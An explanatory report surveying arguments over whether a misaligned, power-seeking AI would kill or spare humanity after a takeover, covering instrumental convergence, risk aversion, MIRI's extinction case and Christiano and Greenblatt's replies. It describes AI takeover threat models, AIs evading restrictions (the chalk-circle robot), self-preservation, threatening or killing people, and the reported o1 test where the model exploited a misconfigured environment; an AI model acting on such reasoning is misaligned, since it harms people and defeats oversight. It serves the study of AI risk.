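# Would a powerful AI with unknown goals spare humanity?

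## The question and the ideas it depends on

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including work that brings power, such as science, engineering, persuasion, business and military strategy. A system that was good enough at all of these, or many such systems acting together, might be able to overpower humanity. This report asks whether such AI would choose to destroy humanity if it could.

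Developers train an AI largely by trial and error rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system attempts a task and gets a score, and a training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The resulting system performs well, but its developers can only partly tell by examining it how it does so or what it is aiming at, so nobody can settle the question by looking up its goals. Answers differ widely. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, the blogger and former grant-maker Holden Karnofsky noted that estimates of the risk from AI with the wrong goals ran from about 1% to about 99%.

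### What it means for an AI to have a goal

Talk of what an AI "wants" can suggest resentment, or a taste for domination. The arguments need something much thinner. Karnofsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculates where each available move might lead and favours moves that fit into a plan ending in checkmate. That is all "aiming" has to mean. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser, some access to its user's bank account, and a request to buy a great television for a great price. This assistant has far more moves available than a chess program does. It could email sellers and lie to them, or find and exploit a hole in a shop's security. If those steps lead towards the television, they are moves like any other, and they require no malice. (Karnofsky is not predicting that shopping assistants will do this, only showing how the behaviour could arise from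 an innocent request.)

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers intended. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the traditional example of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could no longer eat. Misalignment differs from incompetence because it is a fault in what the system is trying to do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. Only the thief resembles a misaligned AI. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned.

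A misaligned AI is not necessarily dangerous, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system which put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. It would hardly be surprising if advanced AIs were misaligned to some degree. The claim that they would be misaligned enough to accept the ruin of humanity in pursuit of their goals needs a separate argument.

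A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake; people file to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated two theses about goals in the form most later writers discuss.

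The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not the kind of wisdom that includes caring about the right things. For example, there is a variant of chess in which each player tries to lose. Carlsmith observes that making a program better at this game will not lead it to discover that it ought to try to win. Bostrom's examples include a highly intelligent AI that could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making paperclips.

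This thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. As Carlsmith acknowledges, it could be true even if most of the AIs that people build have both high intelligence and decent goals. Bostrom also thought that a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, but that is a further claim about engineering, and he made it years before anyone trained large language models on human writing.

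The *instrumental convergence* thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as survival, resources and power. Money, for example, is useful both to someone who wants to sail round the world and to someone who wants to endow a church. For AIs, Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping their present final goals from being altered, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi will calculate none after someone switches it off, and it will calculate more if it has more computers. People matter to this argument both as a possible threat to its goal and as a store of matter and energy the AI could use.

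Thorstad argues that the thesis, as people usually state it, conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will in fact seek power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Someone who does pursue money, for example by turning up for work each month, may have no interest in ruling the world. To get from "power is useful" to "the AI disempowers humanity", one has to show that the AI would seek power, would seek that much of it, and would have no other goals that weighed heavily enough against doing so. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove versions of the thesis, with disputed results.

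### From a goal to a choice

Carlsmith has moved some way in the same direction. In a later essay on when AI power-seeking becomes a worry, he writes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and that what matters is how an AI's options compare overall. His example is an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to abandon her life and go on the run. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants $10 million to spend as a fugitive, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught. The usefulness of money affects only one of these. An AI weighing takeover against carrying on with its work faces the same kind of choice.

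The standard way to make such comparisons precise is *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values an agent puts on each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities. The agent picks the option with the highest total. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, uses a gamble to show how much the choice depends on the way the agent values outcomes. The agent can have $40 for sure, or an even chance of $100 or nothing.

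Suppose first that every dollar is worth the same to the agent. The gamble is then worth half of $100, or $50, so the agent takes it. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral.

Now suppose that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. Thornley and MacAskill use the formula

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

where x is the agent's wealth in dollars and u is the value it puts on that wealth. If the agent starts with nothing, then $40 has a value of about 0.330 and $100 a value of about 0.632. An even chance of the $100 is worth half of 0.632, or 0.316, which is less than 0.330. So this agent takes the sure $40, although the gamble pays more on average. Put another way, the first $40 already gives it 52% of the satisfaction that $100 would, and a coin flip offers only a 50% chance of the whole. This is *risk aversion in resources*.

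Risk aversion comes in degrees, and a risk-averse agent can still take some risks. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that an agent with this formula values the coin flip the same as a certain payment of about $38. It would take a certain $39 over the coin flip, but it would choose the coin flip over a certain $37.

For a dangerous AI, the coin flip corresponds to an attempt at takeover, and the $40 to whatever the AI could get by cooperating with people. The AI need not care about resources for their own sake. If it wants paperclips, its attitude to risk shows in how it chooses between a sure supply of money or computing power and a chance of vastly more. Risk aversion doesn't involve kindness, since an AI could be extremely cautious and not care at all whether people live.

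### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

People discussing AI risk often use several terms for the worst outcomes interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and proponents switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk without saying whether these differ.

*Takeover* means that misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans by means other than trade whose terms it honours. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An AI that sold people things and kept its bargains would not have taken over in this sense, however rich it became.

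*Disempowerment* means that humans survive but no longer control their future. Many competing AIs could bring this about without any one of them ruling the world. Carlsmith compares humans in that position to chimpanzees, which have no say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution governs the world.

*Extinction* means the death of every human. Redwood Research counts only deaths caused by a takeover, and only if the last human dies within 300 years of the takeover. If AIs kept thousands of people alive in a shelter and turned the rest of Earth into one large factory, that would be horrifying, but it would not be extinction.

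These outcomes therefore need separate forecasts. Redwood Research's rough guess is that, if misaligned AI takes over, literal extinction is around 25% likely, with about half of living people dying on average across the possibilities. Someone who accepted that figure and put the chance of takeover at 40% (a number chosen only for the arithmetic) would put the chance of extinction by this route at 10%. Quoting the 40% as the chance that "AI kills everyone" would overstate that person's estimate fourfold. A low estimate for extinction is also compatible with near-certainty that people will lose control of their future, and a failed takeover attempt could still kill a great many people.

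The same problem affects *P(doom)*, the field's term for a person's probability that AI brings catastrophe. Some people mean extinction by it, some mean takeover, and others mean a ruined future. "Existential catastrophe" is hardly clearer. Carlsmith defines it roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so permanent disempowerment can qualify even if everyone survives. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" for extinction and describe Carlsmith's scenarios as ending in extinction, but his argument does not require anyone to die.

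### The chain of questions

To reach the conclusion that a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out, one has to answer yes to each of these:

1. Do people build an AI capable of overpowering them?
2. Is it misaligned?
3. Does it try to take over?
4. Does it succeed?
5. Do people then die?

Carlsmith's analysis is the best-known attempt to spell out such a chain, and its six premises closely cover the first four questions. It concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power over people would help those plans. The first two premises are that such systems will become feasible by 2070 and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third, on alignment, is that it will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive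 enough to deploy. The fourth is that some of them will seek power on a scale that does more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth is that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. The last is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be and leaves question 5 open.

Whether an AI would seek power is a separate question from whether it would succeed. An AI that sought power would need money, computing hardware and some control over factories or human labour, and it might have to get them while people, and perhaps other AIs, were working to stop it. Carlsmith thinks its success would be far from certain.

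But the two questions also affect each other, since an AI's decision to try depends on how likely it thinks success is. The phrase "able to overpower humanity" covers a wide range of AIs. An AI at one end could take over easily, by many different routes. As Carlsmith's later essay explains, such an AI need not worry about failure, and if it objects to some methods, it can probably find a route that avoids them, so even a mild preference for having the power might be enough for it to try. An AI at the other end has an even chance of winning and a lot to lose, so the employee's deliberations or the $40 gamble are a much better guide to its choice. Some of the disagreement about what an AI would choose probably comes from people picturing AIs at different points in this range.

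The answer to Question 5 depends on what the AI does once it has won. Its *industrial expansion*, the rapid growth of its factories and energy use, could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. But the AI might also have *slight concern*, a motive to keep humans alive for which it would give up only a tiny share of its resources.

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them while using the energy and matter around them for other purposes, and that giving it even a little concern is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that sparing people would require so few of a victorious AI's resources that even a tiny preference for their survival could be enough to save them. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would accept a modest payment rather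 than attempt a takeover, provided it thought the payment was more likely to arrive than the takeover was to succeed. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments from instrumental convergence fail to show that AIs with a wide range of goals would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree.

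## The case that almost any goal leads to extinction

Some of the most confident forecasts of extinction come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI alignment for two decades. In 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is *superintelligence*, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In *The Problem*, also from 2025, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

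That forecast rests on two easily confused claims, first that a superintelligence with no concern for people would kill them, and second that a superintelligence would have no such concern. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 to defend only the first. When commenters pressed him about AIs that might care a little, he added a line near the top restricting the post to an AI that was "truly indifferent to humanity". He also told them that this point "alone is not enough to carry the argument" that AI will probably kill everyone, and that the indifference needs a separate argument.

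On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares added the condition that the AI is using the world's resources for its own ends. The mechanisms below assume both conditions, and that the AI is able to win.

### Fuel, sunlight and waste heat

Yudkowsky's old slogan is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares starts with the energy in those atoms. Living things store a lot of it, which is why animals eat plants and one another. He recalls that burning the biosphere would give a one-off gain of about as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for ten days, though he warns that he hasn't redone the calculation in years.

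An AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible, and doesn't mind killing people, would have reason to kill everyone for even ten days' worth of fuel. The extra fuel would let it launch its space probes slightly sooner, and because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying distant galaxies out of reach, an earlier launch would let it reach more of them.

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy as long as the biosphere holds more than the AI would use to collect it. The usual objection is that space is full of energy, so the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that the AI does not have to choose between the biosphere and the Sun, because it can take both.

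The AI could also kill people without touching them, by taking the sunlight. A *Dyson sphere* is a hypothetical shell of collectors around a star that captures nearly all of its light. If an AI built one around the Sun, Earth would freeze. Yudkowsky worked out what it would cost the AI to leave a gap for Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by MIRI in 2024. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and lies about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that falls on it is roughly

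(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault would be about $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, Yudkowsky says, but then it is the wanting that explains the purchase, and his wealth explains very little. Even if he threw his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had made three billion purchases, and there are far more than three billion things he might have bought.

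So Yudkowsky thinks the size of the solar system is beside the point. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people alive could manage that in a much smaller solar system, and an AI that didn't would have no reason to bother in this one. (Christiano, as mentioned earlier, draws nearly the opposite lesson from how low the price is.)

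MIRI argues that people could also die as a side effect of an AI's industrial growth. An AI that thinks much faster than people and builds self-replicating machinery could expand its industry exponentially, and the resulting heat and waste might make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. This could happen even if the AI never built a Dyson sphere and had no use for human bodies. Christiano, who rejects much of Soares's case, finds this route considerably more plausible than the Dyson sphere.

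### People as a source of rivals

In all the mechanisms so far, human deaths are a side effect of something else the AI is doing. Soares describes another in which the AI kills people deliberately. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another with different goals, and the second could threaten the first even if unaided humans could not.

The AI could guard against this by watching everyone on Earth indefinitely, while some of them tried to evade it, or by making all its infrastructure robust against whatever people built next. Soares expects the AI to find killing everyone easier than either option.

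This reason would apply even to an AI with fairly modest energy needs, as long as it wanted to keep what it had. But it depends on people still being able to build a competitor, which would require chips, power and laboratories. An AI that already controlled those would face less of a threat, so the motive is probably strongest during a takeover and shortly afterwards, before the AI's position is secure.

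### Cows, horses and trade

People are much more powerful than cows but keep them around because they are useful, so perhaps an AI would do the same with humans. Soares replies that cows survive partly because nobody yet knows how to take a cow apart and reassemble the pieces into something people would rather have. Researchers are trying to grow meat in laboratories, and if they succeed, the number of cows might collapse.

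The history of horses suggests that being useful offers poor protection once something else can do the work better. People used horses for transport and farm work until machines did those jobs better, and then the number of horses fell dramatically. The horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them. Soares accepts this, and he thinks humans could survive only for a similar reason. An AI would not kill people if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy whatever else it could make from the same atoms. The analogy therefore doesn't support a prediction of extinction where the stronger party has some affection for the weaker one.

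A more sophisticated version of the objection appeals to *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia is better at producing both hot dogs and buns. It needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

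Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic, but the example assumes that Sylvania's workers survive and keep their land. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania. When Europeans reached the Americas, they could have traded with the people who lived there, but the principle doesn't imply that trade would have been worth more to the Europeans than the land. Similarly, an AI would compare what people produce with what it could produce itself from the sunlight and matter that keep them alive. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if what people produce were worth more.

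Soares extends this argument to human bodies. He argues that once an AI can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner than you are, or into a drone that works without pay, it gains more by taking you apart than by trading with you. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI that valued interesting minds could probably build more interesting ones than ours out of the same material.

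I think this is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to survive by being useful. It is weaker while an AI still depends on human workers and institutions. During that period, the AI might gain a lot by dealing honestly with people, although MIRI would expect it to cooperate only until it no longer needed them.

### Why some AI would take everything

All of this assumes the AI wants more than it could get without harming anyone. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument about sunlight depends on at least one superintelligence trying to take all of it, rather than every one settling for a few gigawatts.

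His simplest reason for expecting this is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another one. Companies want systems that can cure cancer or do original engineering, and he doubts that an easygoing mind could do either. So they will keep training for tenacity.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. OpenAI was testing o1's ability to break into computers, and in one test the program it was meant to attack had failed to start. o1 scanned the network and found that, because of a mistake in the setup, it could reach the software that controlled the test machines. It used that software to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text it was supposed to find.

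o1 was impressively persistent, but it was doing a task its testers had set, and it was finished once it had the text. The example shows that a model can get around an unexpected obstacle, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model would want unlimited resources.

Yudkowsky argues that a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to serve it, since that could be the laziest way to get what it wants. He also argues that if training leaves an AI with a messy collection of a hundred preferences, probably at least one of them has no natural stopping point, so a little more energy would always let the AI satisfy it a little better. That preference alone might be enough to make a Dyson sphere worth building.

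The commercial argument, if it works, supports a slightly different conclusion from the one about almost any goal. It allows for plenty of AIs whose goals would be harmless, and says that companies will not stop at those. Whether the ambitious AI then gets its way depends on what the other AIs do, and on whether governments let companies keep going. (Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop them.)

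### Why they expect indifference

The remaining claim is that a superintelligence would not care about people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training selects for behaviour, and the system acquires whatever drives happen to produce that behaviour.

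They compare this to evolution. In prehistoric times, people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for calories as such. Much later, people had enough control over their surroundings to invent sucralose, which is sweet and has no nutritional value. Someone who knew only that evolution rewards survival and reproduction would have struggled to predict sucralose or the peacock's tail.

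Suppose developers train an AI to produce responses that people approve of. The AI might come to want expressions of happiness and, once it has more power, discover that drugging people is a good way to get them. Or it might want something stranger, as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. It could harm people in either case without disliking them. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, other things being equal, but people still destroy their forests because they want the land.

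Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to have some relation to human ones, since AIs learn from so much human writing. But in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, another page of the book's supplement, they predict that the relation will be tangential and strange. Nearly all mammals and birds care for their young, but the offspring of only a few species care for their parents. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why training would reproduce the conditions that led humans to do so.

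MIRI's researchers argue that a bad outcome is more likely than a good one, because most possible goals are best served by states of the world in which humans could not live. Being unable to predict an AI's goals doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely, they say, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it even odds.

Not knowing an AI's goals is no reason to assign even odds. But we can't get the right odds by counting possible goals like lottery tickets, because each ticket is equally likely to be drawn, while training plainly makes some goals more likely than others. A lot therefore depends on the comparison with evolution, which is supposed to show that training will not favour the goals we need. Whether it shows this depends on how training works, not on how many goals are possible.

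It is easier to show that few goals lead to a wonderful future than to show that few goals leave anyone alive, and the case for extinction needs the second claim. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring about people in the right way is a "small, narrow target". Their example is a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might repeat the same "best" day forever. (They do not expect this to happen, because anyone skilled enough to get that close would probably fix the last mistake.) That future would be a terrible waste, but the people in it would be alive, so missing this target does not necessarily mean extinction.

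Soares's forecast is more qualified than the book's title. Replying to commenters on the 2023 post, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expects such an AI to replace people with a version it likes better, which he counts as killing them. He assigns a low probability to people surviving but being confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He also says he can't rule out with high confidence some small future for humanity, for example in a zoo kept by aliens who had bought records of human brains from the AI. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky write that they expect superintelligence to "just kill us — but only mostly".

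### How the reasons add up to confidence

The book distinguishes hard calls from easy calls. Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will play against you, but it is easy to predict that you will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result of building superintelligence is also an easy call, even though its goals and methods are impossible to predict.

Soares calls human extinction under an indifferent AI "overdetermined", meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. An AI with no use for human bodies might still take the sunlight, and if it left the Sun alone, it might still want to prevent people from building a rival. An objection to one of these mechanisms therefore doesn't rule out the others.

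Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are four such reasons, and each has a 70% chance of being enough to make an indifferent AI kill everyone. If they are independent, the chance that none is enough is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so extinction is about 99% likely. But if there is a 40% chance that the AI cares enough about people to spare them, the chance of extinction falls to about 60%. Adding more reasons can't raise it above 60%, because each one applies only if the AI is indifferent.

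The reasons are not fully independent either. The Dyson sphere and the waste heat both involve an AI that expands as fast as it can. The argument from trade depends on the assumption that the AI has a better use for the resources people live on, and the argument from fuel depends on much the same assumption. Fear of a rival is the reason most likely to be independent of the others.

So I think "overdetermined" is fair for an AI that meets Soares's conditions, but not for the forecast as a whole. A December 2025 Lawfare review of the book names three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The many reasons why an indifferent and victorious AI would kill people don't help answer any of these questions.

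### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

*Goodhart's Law*, which comes from economics, is the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, define an extreme relative of it. Their *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, in its weak version, is the hypothesis that nearly every goal people could specify for an AI would wipe them out if "pursued to the extreme". They take no position on whether it is true. They set out an argument for it that they consider representative, which runs as follows:

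1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of fundamental physics.
2. Unless something prevents it, an AI with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, since it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object well before that point, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them early.
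4. Restrictions on what the AI may do will fail if the AI is powerful enough. It can act through people and organisations, build copies and tools, tamper with the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and his co-authors imagine drawing a chalk circle around a powerful robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could promise to put someone in charge of Earth in return for their help. It could turn some of its own parts into a second robot that the order doesn't cover. Or it could damage its cameras and walk out because it can no longer see the line.

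The first step has to claim more than that the AI's goal contains a mistake. Thorstad's AI that slightly overvalues green tea has an imperfect goal, but if it also cares a lot about keeping people alive, it has no obvious reason to kill them. The worry has to be that people will specify "keeping people alive" badly too. For instance, an AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans. MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic. They think developers are nowhere near able to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even a bad one, and that its goal will end up unrelated to anything they specified.

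Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a mathematical model would need to test the argument. They compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help settle that dispute, but not if the Moon in it stands still. A model of AI risk in which the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails similarly, because it leaves out the difficulty of saying what harm is. A useful model would also have to let the AI take apart nearly anything in its surroundings, include an outcome that represents human extinction, and give the AI at least one of the ways around restrictions from step 4.

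Each of these requirements makes the model harder to solve. Experts can find near-optimal strategies for some versions of poker, but not for anything that resembles the real world. The alternative is to experiment, which might mean building increasingly powerful AI and running the risk of extinction. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

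In the weak version of the law, they use "pursued to the extreme" to mean the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may not be achievable in practice. This version does not predict that any actual AI will push its goal that far, so someone sceptical of AI risk could accept it without contradiction. Such a prediction would require what they call a quantitative version, which they do not offer. It would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster and how that amount varies from one goal to another.

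Yudkowsky and Soares need something closer to the quantitative version, because their forecast is about systems that companies may build. They rely mainly on the arguments about tenacity to conclude that such systems would pursue their goals far enough to kill everyone. But an AI could pursue its goal very far and still stop just short of killing everyone, if stopping there barely hindered that goal and the AI had even a slight reason to stop.

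## The case that sparing humans would cost an AI almost nothing

Soares argued that an indifferent AI would gain something by killing everyone. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He argued that such a small gain would rarely decide the matter, because almost any preference about people would outweigh it, whether the AI slightly wanted them to live or to die.

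Christiano still thought billions of deaths were reasonably likely if AI took over, but he expected most of the danger to come from something other than the AI's need for atoms and sunlight. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to quantify the risk from each possible cause.

### What the AI would give up

The AI would mainly lose time by sparing people, because it would have to expand its industry a bit more slowly to keep Earth livable. Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. He added that MIRI's views, which he finds implausible, would suggest a delay of only hours or days.

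Each year of waiting puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range, according to Ord (2020), in *The precipice*. A month's delay therefore costs about

1 / (12 × 5 billion) = 1 / 60 billion

of everything the AI could ever reach, which falls inside Christiano's range. Ord was writing about whether humanity needs to hurry into space, so his figure is a useful independent check.

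The other gains from killing people look small next to this. Christiano calls the fuel in the biosphere a rounding error. Supporting people in the long run would take an even smaller share of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a whole star, a few decades after the takeover, would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of them.

How much the AI gives up at the start depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt imagines an AI that expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, then pauses while it moves everyone into them. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and building more in space might delay the AI by up to three years, though probably by less than one. On Ord's figure, even a three-year delay would lose only about 0.6 billionths of the resources the AI could eventually reach. The AI would give up the least by scanning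 people's brains and running them as computer programs ("uploads"), which Greenblatt puts at around a trillionth.

An AI that cared just enough to spare people in one of the ways that took fewer resources might therefore boil the oceans while people sat in shelters. Although that would be a terrible outcome, the people would survive.

Christiano thinks even a very slight desire to spare humanity would be enough for an AI to do it, though Yudkowsky's example of Arnault's $77 showed that needing few resources is not in itself a reason to act. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees no plausible account of an AI's mind that would justify confidence that it won't care even this much. *Moral Attitudes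 of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) likewise calls keeping humans well a negligible burden for a sufficiently advanced AI.

But a tiny fraction of an enormous total can still be a lot. The reachable universe contains roughly 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, so an AI that delays by a month loses about a third of a galaxy, or some 17 billion stars. People also dispute whether slight concern for humans would make an AI give up a fixed share of what it has or only a fixed amount. Christiano's argument needs something closer to a fixed share.

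### What Christiano expects to kill people instead

Christiano still worries that billions of people could die, but he names war between AIs, rather than indifference, as the most likely cause. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by moving a few days faster, but doing so could let one of them seize a much larger share from the others. An AI in that position might wreck Earth's climate or take what people need to live, even though it would have spared them in peacetime.

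The AI might also be too weak to win safely. It might threaten to kill large numbers of people unless governments back down, and then carry out the threat. Or killing people might be the only way it can make sure they can't stop it.

The AI might also have unusual preferences that conflict with human survival. For example, it might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike people. Christiano thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

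Soares replied that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He attributed the disagreement to their different views on how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If one AI gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it, it doesn't need to hurry to prepare for a war. The cause of human deaths that Christiano considers most likely then becomes much less likely, and humanity's survival depends much more on whether that AI cares about people at all.

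### Greenblatt's three routes to death

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if misaligned AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die. He disagrees about how likely they are to lack such a motive.

His estimates all assume a takeover has already happened. He uses "death" slightly more broadly than usual. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to make them adore it, he would count that as killing them. He would also count uploading someone without their consent, unless they would be fine with it after thinking it over.

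The first way people could die is in the takeover itself. Killing people might help an AI win power or keep it before its hold is secure, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. A weaker AI is more likely to need to kill people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

After taking over, an AI might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere as it expands its industry, because it cares less about people than about avoiding delay. Even very slight concern for people could save most of them at this stage, because sparing them would delay the AI so little. The same concern would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when the AI's whole future might be at stake.

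Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans will have featured heavily in its training, so it could end up with strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the state of the particular humans alive today. Evolution gave humans some reason to be spiteful, but Christiano can't see what an AI would gain from spite during training.

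An AI could also harm people to carry out a threat against another powerful agent that cares about them. Greenblatt says this would probably be worse for them than death.

### Rebuilding the arithmetic

Industrial expansion accounts for most of Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of extinction. To estimate the risk from expansion, he starts with the chance that the AI has a small motive to spare humans, which he puts at about 85%. The AI might itself care about people, or aliens or other distant agents might reward it for keeping humans alive.

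A small motive might exist and still fail to save anyone, which he thinks happens about 20% of the time. That leaves

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

He gives three reasons why it might not be enough. One is impatience. Suppose an AI values any outcome 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then costs it about one part in 1,200 of everything it hopes for, which is some 50 million times more than the one part in 60 billion that it costs a patient AI. (Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over in the first place, and more reason to accept a deal.)

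Another is a race between AIs that can't coordinate, where any AI that slowed down for people's sake would lose a substantial part of its share. This is close to Christiano's war, but it doesn't require any fighting.

Lastly, the AI might never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are usually bad at acting on very minor priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take very little effort. An AI redesigning the whole planet might be better at this, but it could make a mistake or have a limited capacity for pursuing things it barely cares about.

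Greenblatt then makes two optimistic adjustments. First, he gives a 30% chance that AIs care much more than they need to, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, in which case the obstacles above would probably not matter. This lowers the 20% failure rate to about 15%. Second, some AIs may not want to expand rapidly at all, although this helps only if no other powerful AI wants to either.

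He estimates about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The other two routes add less to the chance of extinction.

| Route | Guess about deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

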